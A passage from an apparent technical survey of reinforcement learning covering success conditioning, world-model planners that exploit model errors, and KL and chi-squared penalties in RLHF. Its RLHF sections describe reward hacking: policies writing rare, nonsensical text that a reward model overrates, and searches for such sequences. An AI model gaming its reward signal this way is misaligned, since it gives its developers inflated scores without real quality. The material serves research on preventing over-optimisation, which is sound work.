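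Despite these failures, developers often train language models on the models' own successful answers, and this usually helps. Russo explains why by studying *success conditioning*, in which a policy imitates the actions from all trajectories that met some criterion. If the criterion matches the designer's goal, exact success conditioning can't make the policy worse.

For a single decision, the proof is short. Let π(a) be the original probability of action a, Q(a) its success rate and V the average success rate. By Bayes' rule, the new probability is π(a)Q(a)/V, so the new success rate is

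Σ π(a)Q(a)²/V = V + Var(Q)/V,

and a variance is never negative. The relative improvement, Var(Q)/V², also equals the *χ² divergence* of the new policy from the old, which is the average squared relative change in the actions' probabilities. Russo proves the corresponding identity at every state of a longer task. He also shows that success conditioning achieves the largest improvement, to a first approximation, that any policy can achieve within that distance of the original.

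The method is conservative, and it typically fails by changing the policy very little. If two actions succeed 49.5 and 50.5 per cent of the time and the original policy chooses them equally often, success conditioning raises the success rate from 50 to 50.005 per cent, a hundredth of the gain from always choosing the better action.

Returns that vary by degree need a success criterion that preserves their mean. Russo rescales the returns to lie between 0 and 1, then labels each trajectory a success with probability equal to its rescaled return. In the running example, a return of 10 always counts as a success and a return of 1 counts one time in ten. The gamble therefore succeeds 5 per cent of the time and the steady plan 10 per cent. The table compares this criterion with two simpler ones, starting from an agent that gambles half the time and earns 0.75 on average.

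| What counts as success | Share of gambles after imitation | Mean return |
|---|---|---|
| A return of 10 | 100% | 0.50 |
| Any return, with probability R/10 | 33% | 0.83 |
| Any positive return | 5% | 0.98 |

The last criterion does better than the faithful one because it separates the actions more sharply. Russo shows that any substitute criterion multiplies the faithful criterion's gain by two factors. The first is how much more the success rates vary between actions, relative to their average, and the second is how well those rates correlate with the true values. Counting any positive return makes the gain 2.7 times as large. Requiring a return of 10 separates the actions even more sharply, by a factor of 3, but the correlation is −1, so the gain becomes a loss.

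With more actions, the change can be gradual. Russo simulates 100 actions, of which 99 average 0.5 but often yield close to 0 or 1, while one reliably yields about 0.9. At first, raising the threshold for success singles out the reliable action. Beyond a certain point, it favours volatile actions that occasionally yield more, and imitation makes the policy worse.

Luck can also distort learning in longer tasks, even with a faithful criterion. Successful trajectories pass through fortunate states more often than the new policy will, because copying their actions doesn't reproduce their luck. The guarantee still holds if the policy matches the successful actions exactly at every state. However, a neural network only approximates them, and its errors may be largest in the states that the successful trajectories rarely visited.

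Success conditioning is also poor at discovering new behavior, because an action the original policy never took keeps a probability of zero, however good it is. Russo warns that repeated rounds could stall for lack of exploration.

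## Planning in a learned world model, with a penalty on implausible states

A policy that imitates the luckiest trajectories learns actions that succeeded by chance. A planner that searches a learned model can similarly choose actions that score well only because the model is wrong. A *world model* is a function, fitted to recorded data, that predicts the next state from the current state and action. To plan, the agent uses the model to predict, one step at a time, the states that would follow from a candidate sequence of actions. It adds up the predicted rewards, then changes the actions to raise the total.

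Planners search in two main ways. Gradient-based planners calculate how a small change in each action would affect the total and adjust all the actions together. The *cross-entropy method* (CEM) samples hundreds of random action sequences, keeps the best and samples the next batch around them. Many agents carry out only the first part of a plan and then replan from the state they reach, which limits the damage from a bad prediction.

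Suppose a model correctly predicts the value of 99 per cent of plans, and those values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the other 1 per cent, it predicts 10 when the true value is 0. A planner that picks the plan with the highest predicted value from ten random plans has about a 10 per cent chance of picking one of the overvalued plans, and the true value of its choice is 0.82 on average. With 100 plans, that chance is 63 per cent and the average true value falls to 0.36. With 300, the average true value is only 0.05. The average predicted value of the chosen plan rises from 1.8 with ten plans to 6.7 with 100 and 9.6 with 300.

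### A penalty on unfamiliar trajectories

Boney, Di Palo and colleagues demonstrated the problem on a simulated chemical reactor in *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders* (2019). The planner had to adjust three valves to raise production from 100 to 130 kilomoles per hour while keeping the pressure below 3,000 kilopascals. They trained a neural network on about half a million steps of operation by conventional controllers, then optimised the valve settings for the next 30 hours with 10,000 gradient steps. The resulting plan moved the valves abruptly. In the simulator, the reactor strayed far from the model's prediction and exceeded the pressure limit.

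They compare this to an adversarial attack, in which someone alters an image until a classifier mislabels it. Here the planner attacks the agent's own model, and a better optimiser is more likely to succeed.

Their remedy is to maximise

G + α log p(trajectory),

where G is the predicted return, p is the probability of the trajectory under past experience and α sets the strength of the penalty. An implausible state is here one that is improbable under the recorded data. A penalty on distance from a reference policy would limit only the actions, whereas this one also covers the states they lead to.

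Estimating p directly is difficult, so Boney and colleagues use a *denoising autoencoder*, a network trained to remove random noise from recorded stretches of states and actions. If the noise is normal with variance σ², the best possible denoiser is

g(x) = x + σ² × the slope of log p at x,

where p is now the density of the noisy data. The correction g(x) − x therefore points towards more familiar values. If the recorded values have mean 0 and variance 1, and σ² is 0.1, the denoiser divides its input by 1.1. It moves a value of 1 by 0.09 and a value of 5 by 0.45. The planner subtracts α times the square of this correction from the predicted return.

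The squared correction is only a rough substitute for log p. If the records contain two equally common speeds, 2 and 10, a speed of 6 may be very rare. But the denoiser leaves it at 6, because 2 and 10 are equally common and equally far away, so the penalty there is zero.

On the reactor, the penalised plan stayed close to the model's prediction and reached its targets in about ten hours, much faster than the conventional controllers. The penalty also helped on Half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner with six joints. Planning with CEM earned an average return of 10,955 without the penalty and 12,967 with it, although the standard deviations were around 3,000. The benefit was much clearer for gradient-based planning, which failed completely without the penalty, driving the simulator into unstable states, and earned 12,796 with it. In a pole-balancing task with a single action to choose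 at each step, the penalty made no noticeable difference, because the planner stayed close to the data even without it.

When the agent learned from scratch, the penalty helped it find a running gait within a couple of episodes, but its performance stopped improving after about ten. Boney and colleagues attribute this at least partly to a lack of exploration. The penalty discourages unfamiliar trajectories, including those the agent would need to try in order to improve.

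### Penalising the model's uncertainty

Unfamiliarity matters to the planner only because the model may be wrong there, and a model can be accurate some way beyond its data. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, therefore penalise an estimate of the model's error. They study offline learning, in which the agent can't collect new data, and replace the reward r(s, a) with

r(s, a) − λu(s, a),

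where u is an upper bound on the error in the predicted next state. An implausible state in this sense is one where the model may be inaccurate.

The penalty turns the predicted return into a lower bound on the true one. Consider a run that follows the model for t steps and the real environment after that. With t = 0 it is a real run, and as t grows it becomes a purely imagined one. Each increase in t replaces one real transition with a predicted one. Let G(s, a) be the resulting change in the expected true value of the next state. Adding up all these changes gives

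predicted return − true return = γ × the discounted sum of G along the imagined run, on average.

If no reward is larger than r_max in size, no state can be worth more than r_max/(1 − γ), so G is at most u times that amount. This gives

true return ≥ average discounted sum of r − λu along the imagined run, with λ = γr_max/(1 − γ).

A policy with a high penalised return in the model therefore earns at least that much in reality. Yu and colleagues also prove that the policy with the highest penalised return earns at least as much as any other policy's real return minus 2λ times the estimated error along that other policy's imagined run. It should do about as well as the policy that collected the data, since the model is fairly accurate on the states that policy visits.

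The guarantee requires a very heavy penalty. If rewards are at most 1 and γ is 0.99, then λ is 99, and an error bound of 0.01 at each step cancels almost the whole reward. Yu and colleagues instead tune λ for each task. They train several networks, each of which predicts the next state and the spread around it, and set u to the largest predicted spread. As they acknowledge, this estimate has no theoretical guarantee. It also includes the environment's own randomness, so the agent may avoid an action with random outcomes even when the networks predict the distribution of those outcomes accurately. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) notes that inaccurate uncertainty estimates often make such methods perform worse.

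MOPO did better than the same algorithm without the penalty on 11 of 12 standard datasets. The exception was a dataset of partly expert data from a one-legged hopping robot, on which MOPO scored 24, the unpenalised version 56 and simple imitation of the data 112. In another test, the data showed Half-cheetah running, but the new reward was for jumping. MOPO's average return was 4,017, more than twice that of the best recorded trajectory, while the unpenalised version averaged 2,971. A penalty on uncertainty can thus allow new behaviour, provided the model generalises well enough.

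*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) uses a hard limit instead. A detector marks a combination of state and action as known only if the model's error there is guaranteed to be small. Any other combination sends the imagined run to a state called HALT, where the agent stays forever and receives a penalty at every step. MOPO lets the policy cross a short uncertain stretch if the reward beyond it is large enough, but MOReL prevents this by halting the run at the first unknown step.

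They prove that this altered model can't overstate a policy's return by much, but it can understate it badly. The extra shortfall is at most

2r_max/(1 − γ) × the average of γ^T,

where T is the time at which the policy first does something unknown. With r_max = 1 and γ = 0.99, this is about 1.3 if the best policy stays on known ground for 500 steps. If it leaves after 10, the figure is 181, and since returns can only range from −100 to 100, the guarantee says almost nothing. In the experiments, MOReL had the best result in 12 of 20 settings, compared with 5 for the strongest earlier algorithm.

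*Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a milder version that ends the run and sets all later rewards to zero. This deters the agent only if continuing is worth more than zero. In a task like cliff walking, where the agent loses a point with every move, it would score higher by ending the run early.

### A false jackpot and a real one

Suppose a steady plan is worth 1 and has an implausibility of 0. Two other plans each have a predicted value of 10 and an implausibility of 6. One is a false jackpot that is actually worth nothing. The other is a real jackpot that nobody has tried. With a penalty of λ times the implausibility, the steady plan scores 1 and both jackpots score 10 − 6λ.

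The steady plan and both jackpot plans have equal scores at λ = 1.5. The planner ranks both jackpots above the steady plan when λ is smaller, with no way to choose between them, and rejects both when λ is larger. No λ accepts the real jackpot and rejects the false one, because the penalty measures the agent's uncertainty about a plan, which is the same for both. Requiring the score to be a valid lower bound on a plan's value doesn't help either. The false jackpot's value is zero, so λ must be at least 10/6, or about 1.67, and the planner then rejects the real jackpot too.

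Setting λ in effect means guessing how often such predictions come true. If a fraction q of the predicted jackpots are real, an untested one is worth 10q on average, which beats the steady plan when q is above 0.1. If a false jackpot wrecks equipment worth 50, q has to be above 0.85. The implausibility score doesn't measure q or the damage.

A designer also can't choose λ just by checking that predictions match reality. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty for Efficient Offline World Model* (2026) tested several values of λ in MOPO-style training. A larger penalty reduced the gap between imagined and simulated reward but also lowered the imagined reward. In the jackpot example, a planner that always chooses the steady plan has no gap but earns a tenth of the reward it could.

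### Familiar states can be dangerous

A penalty on unfamiliar states makes an agent cautious only if the data come from cautious behaviour. If the data come from a reckless driver who often overtakes on blind bends and rarely waits behind lorries, the agent is penalised more for waiting than for overtaking. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that the data collector's attitude to risk skews the dataset, which also affects what an agent trained on it is uncertain about.

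Rare disasters are harder to deal with. Suppose a plan usually yields a reward of 2, but one time in a thousand it causes a loss of 5,000. Its mean reward is about −3. A record of 500 trials has a 61 per cent chance of containing no disaster. If it contains none, several models trained on it will all predict a reward of 2 every time. The planner will then choose this plan over the steady one at any λ, because there is no uncertainty to penalise.

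When the danger does appear in the data, a planner can handle randomness and ignorance together. *One Risk to Rule Them All* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2022) trains a group of models and treats their combined predictions as a single distribution. If each model predicts a normal distribution with variance σ_A², and their means have variance σ_E², the next state has a total variance of σ_A² + σ_E². The paper's algorithm, 1R2R, samples possible next states from the models and makes the bad ones more likely in the imagined runs, following a risk measure such as CVaR.

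For a normal distribution, the average of the worst tenth of outcomes (the CVaR) is 1.755 standard deviations below the mean. An action with a mean value of 10, σ_A = 3 and σ_E = 4 has a total standard deviation of 5 and a CVaR of about 1.2. A thoroughly tested action with the same mean, σ_A = 5 and σ_E = 0 gets the same score. Scoring the two equally is reasonable for an agent that will act only once.

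Rigter and colleagues tested 1R2R on two simulated tasks with a lot of randomness: converting money at a fluctuating exchange rate and choosing drug doses for HIV patients. TD3+BC, one of the comparison methods, keeps its actions close to the recorded ones. Higher scores are better.

| Method | Currency, average | Currency, worst tenth | HIV, average | HIV, worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1R2R | 78.8 | 64.0 | 73.5 | 53.9 |
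| 1R2R without risk aversion | 99.7 | 31.4 | 56.7 | 41.2 |
| 1R2R with a single model | 80.1 | 61.3 | 64.3 | 47.3 |
| TD3+BC | 100.4 | 27.0 | 70.5 | 35.8 |
| MOPO | 64.7 | 55.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

TD3+BC stays near the data and has the highest average on the currency task, but its worst tenth of runs is poor, so familiar actions can still be risky. Most of 1R2R's advantage in bad runs on that task comes from avoiding randomness, since it scores nearly as well with only one model. It gives up about a fifth of the average, which would be too cautious for an owner who cared only about the average.

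### Trying the untested plan

Combining the two kinds of uncertainty makes less sense when the agent can learn as it goes, as in the earlier gamble with unknown odds. Over 100 turns, a real jackpot would yield 1,000, compared with 100 from the steady plan, while testing a false but harmless one would lose only 1. A single trial is therefore worthwhile if the chance that the jackpot is real exceeds about 0.11 per cent. At λ = 2, a penalised planner would not try it even if that chance were 90 per cent.

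*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) shows the same effect with a choice between two slot machines. One pays 1 with probability one half, and all the data come from it. The agent knows nothing about the other machine, and its models disagree roughly ten times as much about that one. With a large enough penalty, the agent always plays the familiar machine. The paper's alternative is to train a policy with a memory across many models that are consistent with the data. This policy learns to try the unknown machine first and then settle on the better one. It earns slightly less than the cautious agent when the unknown machine is worse and much more when the unknown machine is better.

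Removing the penalty also brings back the problem of overestimated values. Most planners imagine only a few steps and then add an estimate of the final state's value, which tends to be too high in unfamiliar states. Ni and colleagues reduce this error by imagining 64 to 512 steps. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the final estimate keeps 95 per cent of its weight after 5 steps but only 8 per cent after 256. They still measure the models' disagreement, but they use it to decide where to stop an imagined run. Stopping carries no penalty, because the agent still counts the estimated value of what would come next.

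Across 33 datasets, the NEUBAY algorithm performed about as well as the leading cautious methods, and it beat the previous best results on seven. It did best where the recorded behaviour was poor, or moderately good and fairly varied. When the data already contain good behaviour, trying something else is more likely to waste time. The approach also assumes that the agent survives its trials, which would not hold for the delivery robot in the crowd.

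New data can also improve the model itself. *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (2025) describes agents that keep collecting data during training. A policy tends to go wherever the model predicts a high reward, so if the prediction is wrong, the new data correct it. Agents trained offline don't get this correction. *WOMBET* (2026) combines new data with a penalty on uncertain plans. The data refine both the model and its uncertainty estimates, and the penalty shrinks as those estimates do. But the estimates shrink only in places the agent visits, and a strong enough penalty keeps it away from uncertain places, much as the cautious controllers discussed later stop gathering information.

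### How far ahead an imperfect model is safe

Even a very accurate model can rank some policies in the wrong order. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if it ranks one policy above another when the real environment ranks them the other way round. The paper proves that this is essentially unavoidable when the set of available policies is large, meaning that it contains some policy whose action probabilities the designer can adjust slightly in every direction without leaving the set. The only exceptions are when the model ranks every policy correctly, or when all policies have the same value, either in the model or in reality.

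The proof compares the direction of policy change that raises the predicted return fastest with the direction that raises the true return fastest. If these directions differ at any policy, some small change to that policy raises the predicted return and lowers the true one, so the model ranks the original and changed policies in the wrong order. The paper shows that if the directions are the same at every policy, the model must rank all policies correctly. Restricting the agent to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't prevent exploitation. Restricting it to a finite set of policies may, but the paper found no general condition that guarantees this.

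The result is limited because the wrongly ranked policies may differ by a trivial amount, and a planner may never choose the worse one. MOPO and MOReL need only a guarantee that the chosen policy won't perform much worse than its score, so they don't need to rank every pair of policies correctly.

The paper therefore also asks when a model can't be wrong by a large margin. Let δ be the largest error in the predicted probabilities for any state and action, as a total variation distance between 0 and 1, and let rewards lie between 0 and 1. The model and reality can't disagree about two policies by more than ε each, in opposite directions, as long as the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) is no longer than

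H = ½ [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)].

This is the *safe horizon*. For ε = 1, the largest reward available in one step, it simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ. A model with an error of 1 per cent is safe for 11 steps, and one with an error of 0.01 per cent is safe for 101. The paper also gives a simpler rule, that any horizon below √(ε/δ) is safe. A horizon ten times as long therefore requires a model with about a hundredth of the error.

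With the 1-per-cent model and γ = 0.99, the effective horizon and the highest possible return are both 100, and the guarantee rules out only reversals of more than about 50. The paper shows that this bound is tight, so some pairs of models reach it. Ordinary errors are often less harmful than this worst case.

The formula is hard to apply to offline data because δ is the *largest* error anywhere. One untested action can raise δ to 1, which reduces the safe horizon to 1 + ε, however accurate the model is elsewhere. The result also applies only to environments with finitely many states and actions.

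### When a longer search makes the plan worse

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured how often planners exploit current world models. These models predict the features that a vision network extracts from camera images, and the planner searches for actions whose predicted result resembles a picture of the goal. In the Wall task, the agent has to pass through a door between two rooms. CEM ran for 30 rounds, sampling 300 action sequences in each and keeping the best 30. Tian and colleagues carried out the current plan after every round to see whether it worked.

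The success rate on 148 problems rose to 56 per cent after 11 rounds, then fell to 39 per cent after 30. With 60 rounds it was 28 per cent. The predicted distance to the goal shrank throughout. By round 30, CEM's plans failed on 52 per cent of the problems that one of its earlier plans had solved. In seven of the 13 combinations of model, task and planner tested, the final plan failed on 14 to 68 per cent of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on 8 per cent or less.

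These failures are hard to detect by checking whether the predicted states look familiar. For all but one of the failed plans on Wall, the predicted final state was as close to the training data as a real image would be. Novelty scores for predicted states did little better than chance at separating bad plans from good ones. The search had selected for a prediction that resembles the goal, which is itself an ordinary state. Boney and colleagues' autoencoder scores actions together with states, so it might catch some of these plans.

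Limiting each action to the range in the data only partly helped, because the model can still mispredict the result of combining ordinary actions. Tian and colleagues instead train a small network on the recorded data to infer the actions that led from one state to the next. The planner applies this network to the predicted states and penalises any mismatch between the inferred and planned actions. For example, it penalises a plan whose actions add up to 10 if the predicted movement is what actions adding up to 5 usually produce.

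The network compares sums of actions because the models predict one state for every five actions. Many sets of five actions have the same result, so the individual actions can't be recovered from two consecutive states. A version of the check that estimated each action raised success on Wall to 64 per cent, while the version based on sums raised it to 76 per cent. A penalty on disagreement between five models, similar to MOPO, reached 61 per cent. The new check added at most about 3 per cent to planning time.

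This *round-trip check* can separate some false jackpots from real ones because it uses evidence about the particular plan, not just the amount of data nearby. It would still miss an error in which the predicted states look like a normal result of the planned actions. It did not significantly improve planners that rarely lost a solved problem, and in one case the success rate fell from 67 to 52 per cent. On Wall, when each search stopped after ten rounds and the agent could plan a second time, the success rate was 88 per cent without the check and 89 per cent with it.

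### Retraining on the planner's own trajectories

Another remedy is to train the model on the situations that the planner steers toward. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) tried this with one of the world models that Tian and colleagues used. The researchers ran a gradient-based planner, carried out its plans in a simulator and retrained the model on the resulting trajectories. They also tried *adversarial training*, which needs no simulator. It slightly alters recorded states and actions in the direction that most increases the model's error, and trains the model to predict the correct next state. The table gives success rates in per cent, with replanning. PushT involves pushing an object into position, and PointMaze is a navigation task.

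| Task | Original model | Retrained on the planner's trajectories | Adversarial training | CEM, original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | 76 | 76 | 92 | 92 |
| Wall | 80 | 80 | 96 | 82 |
| PointMaze | 68 | 88 | 98 | 92 |

Retraining on the planner's trajectories helped only on PointMaze, and the gap between predicted and true distance to the goal didn't shrink there. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that missing data are not necessarily the cause. They suggest that the predicted distance changes too erratically as the actions change, so a planner that follows its slope gets stuck on actions that are good only in the model. Adversarial training made the predicted distance change more smoothly and reduced the gap, while retraining on the planner's trajectories left it about as erratic as before.

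They found almost no gap for CEM on PointMaze and described CEM as more robust to model error. Tian and colleagues also found no lost problems on PointMaze, but their results on Wall show that CEM's robustness depends on the task.

The failures on Wall came from incorrect position labels. In the images, the agent moved two units for each unit of action, but the labels recorded only one. The model learned both rates, and CEM exploited the contradiction by choosing actions that were too large. CEM solved 42 per cent of 50 test problems when Tian and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the original labels, and 84 per cent when they used corrected labels.

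## Keeping a policy close to a reference when rewards have heavy tails

The planners in the last section exploited errors in a model's predictions. A policy can also exploit errors in the reward, even when every prediction is right. The best-known case is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a method of training chatbots. People compare pairs of responses, and a network called a reward model learns to predict which they prefer. The language model then learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly.

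The reward model has seen only a limited range of responses, so it may give a high score to strange text that nobody would like. Developers therefore keep a copy of the language model from before this stage as a reference, and maximise

average score − β × KL(policy‖reference).

An implausible state here is text that the reference would rarely write. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes this penalty as the most popular way to limit over-optimisation in RLHF as of 2026. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that programs often apply it to each token (a word or part of one). If the policy writes a token that it gives a probability of 0.4 and the reference gives 0.1, the penalty for that token is β ln 4, or about 1.39β. The reward model's score usually comes only at the end of the response.

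As with the exponential weights discussed earlier, the best policy multiplies the reference's probability of each response by exp(score/β), so a smaller β strengthens the preference for high scores.

Developers expected the penalty to work because a reward model should be fairly accurate on text similar to its training data. Gao, Schulman and Hilton supported this view in 2023 by finding that true performance starts to fall if the divergence grows too large.

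### A rare response with an enormous score

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that a small divergence from the reference doesn't guarantee a small change in the average score. They treat the score as the sum of a response's true quality and an error. If the scores of the reference's responses have a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values become rare more slowly than exponentially, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small divergence.

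Suppose the error exceeds t with probability t^−3, for any t above 1. Its average is 1.5, and errors above t average 1.5t. A new policy gives responses with errors above t with probability ε and otherwise behaves like the reference. It has multiplied the probability of the extreme responses by εt³, so

KL ≤ ε ln(εt³) ≤ 3ε ln t,

gain in average score ≈ 1.5εt.

With t = 10^6 and ε = 0.001, the divergence is at most 0.04 and the gain is about 1,500. The penalty would outweigh this gain only if β were above roughly 36,000, and with a larger t even that β would be too small. The policy can also keep the same gain while the divergence shrinks toward zero. With t = 10^9 and ε = 10^−6, for example, the divergence is at most 0.00006.

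If the error is unrelated to quality, the extreme responses are no better than any others, so the 1,500 points bring users no benefit. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome *catastrophic Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

The penalty is so small because it averages the logarithms of the probability ratios. The new policy makes the extreme responses 10^15 times as likely, but the logarithm of 10^15 is only 34.5, and only one response in a thousand adds that much to the average. The earlier policy that gambled half the time instead of a tenth of the time had a divergence of 0.51, about 12 times the bound of 0.04. A KL penalty therefore restrains frequent, moderate departures from the reference much better than rare, extreme ones.

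But training might never find such a policy. Under the reference, a response with an error above 10^6 has a probability of 10^−18, so an algorithm that learns from sampled responses would not come across one. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that many other policies also score well and that the result depends on how training proceeds. They think the failure is more likely when developers adjust β to hold the divergence at a fixed target. Once the score is very high, the policy can gain more by giving up quality and using the divergence this frees to make its rare errors more extreme.

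### When errors have light tails

The penalty works much better if the error exceeds t with probability e^−t. Moving probability ε to responses with error above t then gains about εt and adds about εt to the divergence. A gain of 1,500 requires a divergence of about 1,500, and with a divergence of 0.04 no policy can gain more than 0.31.

Even here β has to be above 1, or the penalty grows more slowly than the gain. The regulator's KL formula gives the highest penalised score any policy can reach as β ln E[exp(score/β)], where the average is over the reference's responses. For an exponential tail like this one, that value is finite only when β is above 1. For a normal distribution it is finite at every positive β, while for a heavy tail it is infinite at every β, which is the "euphoria" of the risk-seeking controller.

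Kwa and colleagues also show that when tails are light, lowering β towards zero raises the best policy's average quality without limit, provided that quality is independent of error and has no upper limit. This is because exp(score/β) is the product of a factor for quality and an independent factor for error, so reweighting by it favours high quality exactly as strongly as it would if there were no error. If quality and error are both normal with a variance of 1, the best policy at β = 0.5 raises the average score by 4, and half of that gain is in quality. The theorem needs tails lighter than any exponential, because otherwise no best policy exists once β is small enough.

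The error's independence from quality matters as much as its tails. In a counterexample from the same paper, quality is normal with a variance of 1. The error is normal with a standard deviation of 2 if quality lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The reward model is therefore right on average at every level of quality. But a score above 6 is over a million times more likely to come from a mediocre response with a large error than from an excellent one. As the required score rises, average quality approaches a limit of 1. The paper gives the limit as 0, but mediocre responses with quality near 1 need the smallest error to reach a given score, so they eventually make up nearly all the responses that reach it.

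Dependence can also be harmless. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study quality and error that are jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c. Among responses that score above a high threshold m, average quality is about

m(a + c)/(a + b + 2c).

This keeps rising with m as long as a + c is positive, meaning that score and quality are positively correlated to begin with. They state the result for when quality varies more than the error, which guarantees that a + c is positive.

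When the error is heavy-tailed and depends on quality, optimising the measure can reduce quality rather than just fail to improve it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which over-optimising the measure is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct an example of the strong form where large errors tend to occur on bad responses. If the error has the t^−3 tail of the worked example, quality averages 1 across all responses but only about a millionth among those that score above 100.

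### The tails of real reward models

To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one built on Pythia 1.4B. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by the chatbot Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia scores looked roughly normal, as did Starling's scores for the chatbot's text. Starling's scores for random tokens had a somewhat heavier tail than a normal distribution, but the tests were inconclusive about whether it was heavy in the strict sense.

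Random samples reveal little about the far tail, so the study also included a search for sequences that Starling would overrate. The best one scored about 2.2, compared with an average of 0.3 for Llama's own responses, and Llama would write it with a probability of about e^−1340. A policy that gave this response 1 per cent of the time would have a divergence of 13.35 and raise its average score by only about 0.02 points. With the same divergence, the policy could instead always give a response from the top-scoring 1 in 630,000 of Llama's own.

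This is reassuring about those two models, but the search covered only a tiny fraction of possible sequences. It also measured scores rather than errors, because nobody can observe true quality directly. If the scores are light-tailed, the errors probably are too, but this isn't proven.

If errors were light-tailed and independent of quality, stronger optimisation should keep improving quality, yet Gao and colleagues found that it eventually reduces it. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors depend on quality. They add that a better search might find heavier tails, or that the OpenAI reward models in Gao's experiments might have had them. In any case, they conclude that the KL penalty can't fully explain why RLHF works as well as it does.

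### Squaring the ratio

A designer can remove the heavy tail by capping the reward, but this is appropriate only when the extreme values are errors. A trading agent's extreme profits and losses can be real, and capping them removes the incentive to make a huge gain larger or a huge loss smaller beyond the cap.

Another option is to penalise the χ² divergence, the average squared relative change in probabilities that appeared in the discussion of success conditioning. Let Q be the reference's distribution over responses, P the new policy's, X the error, and μ and σ the mean and standard deviation of X under Q. The gain in average error is then

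Σ (P − Q)(X − μ) = Σ [√Q (X − μ)] × [(P − Q)/√Q] ≤ σ√χ².

The last step applies the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which a sum of products is at most the square root of the product of the two sums of squares. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses the same step in its proofs.

The error with the t^−3 tail has a standard deviation of 0.87, so no policy with a χ² of at most 0.04 can gain more than 0.17 from it. The policy that moved a probability of 0.001 to errors above 10^6 has a χ² of about 10^12, so a penalty of λ√χ² outweighs its gain of 1,500 whenever λ is above 0.0015. Moving the same probability to errors above a higher threshold t doesn't help, because √χ² grows as t^1.5 and the gain only as t.

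The bound fails if the variance is infinite. Suppose the error exceeds t with probability t^−1.5, so that its mean is still finite. Moving probability ε onto outcomes with error above t then yields a gain of about 3εt, while √χ² is only about εt^0.75. For large t, this penalty also fails to prevent rare, extreme departures from the reference.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, study the wider family of Rényi divergences. Order 1 is the KL divergence, order 2 is ln(1 + χ²), and higher orders penalise large probability ratios more severely. They prove that a limit on any order above 1 keeps the average reward finite when the chance that the reward exceeds t falls like exp(−t^θ), with θ positive. Such tails can be heavy, but they are lighter than the power laws above. The best policy under an order-2 limit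 also reweights responses less drastically than the best policy under a KL limit. It multiplies each response's probability by how far the score exceeds a threshold, rather than by the exponential of the score.

They tested this by training a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on the scores of a small reward model, using a larger reward model as a stand-in for true quality. Since ordinary reward models look light-tailed, they created heavy tails by raising the size of each score to a power of 6, 8 or 10 while keeping its sign. Under the KL penalty, the larger reward model's score rose and then collapsed as the policy moved away from the reference, but under Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10 it rose and levelled off.

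A second test, in which the policy attacked a reward model directly with token sequences, including nonsensical ones, gave similar results. These runs used β = 1 for every Rényi order. A Rényi divergence of order above 1 is at least as large as the KL divergence, so part of the benefit may come from a heavier penalty rather than its different shape.

With an unaltered reward model, the difference was smaller. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a chatbot five times with each penalty and had another language model compare its responses with the reference policy's. The median win rate was 52.8 per cent with the χ² penalty and 51.5 per cent with the KL penalty. All five χ² runs won between 52 and 54 per cent of comparisons, but one KL run exploited the reward model's errors and won only 12 per cent.

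### Actions and the states they lead to

RLHF penalties compare the probabilities of actions. This is enough for a chatbot that writes a single response, because each sequence of tokens leads to a different state. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that penalising the KL divergence of the actions is then equivalent to penalising the KL divergence of the states visited. In most other tasks, a small change in an agent's actions can add up to a large change in the states it visits.

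Suppose a system starts in a good state, and at each step the reference policy has a 1 per cent chance of moving it permanently to a bad one. With γ = 0.99, the reference spends half of its discounted time in the bad state. A policy that raises the chance to 2 per cent spends two thirds of its discounted time there. The average KL divergence between the two policies' actions is 0.0013, but the divergence between the states they visit is 0.057, over 40 times as large. Laidlaw and colleagues use a similar example to show that penalties on action probabilities can't guarantee an improvement. For any standard penalty of this kind, they construct a task in which some policy improves the penalised score but lowers the true reward.

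They propose instead to penalise the χ² divergence between *occupancy measures*, which record the discounted share of time that a policy spends in each state taking each action. This does give a guarantee. Let r be the correlation between measured and true reward over the states and actions that the reference visits. If gains are in standard deviations of each reward under the reference, then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [measured gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)].

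With r = 0.8, χ² = 0.25 and a measured gain of 0.4, the true gain is at least (0.4 − 0.3)/0.8, or 0.125. With r = 0.4, the difference in parentheses is negative, and the formula no longer rules out a loss. The guarantee also requires that the new policy does only things the reference sometimes does, because the correlation does not cover rewards for anything else. In some tasks, no policy makes the difference positive, even though a policy better than the reference exists.

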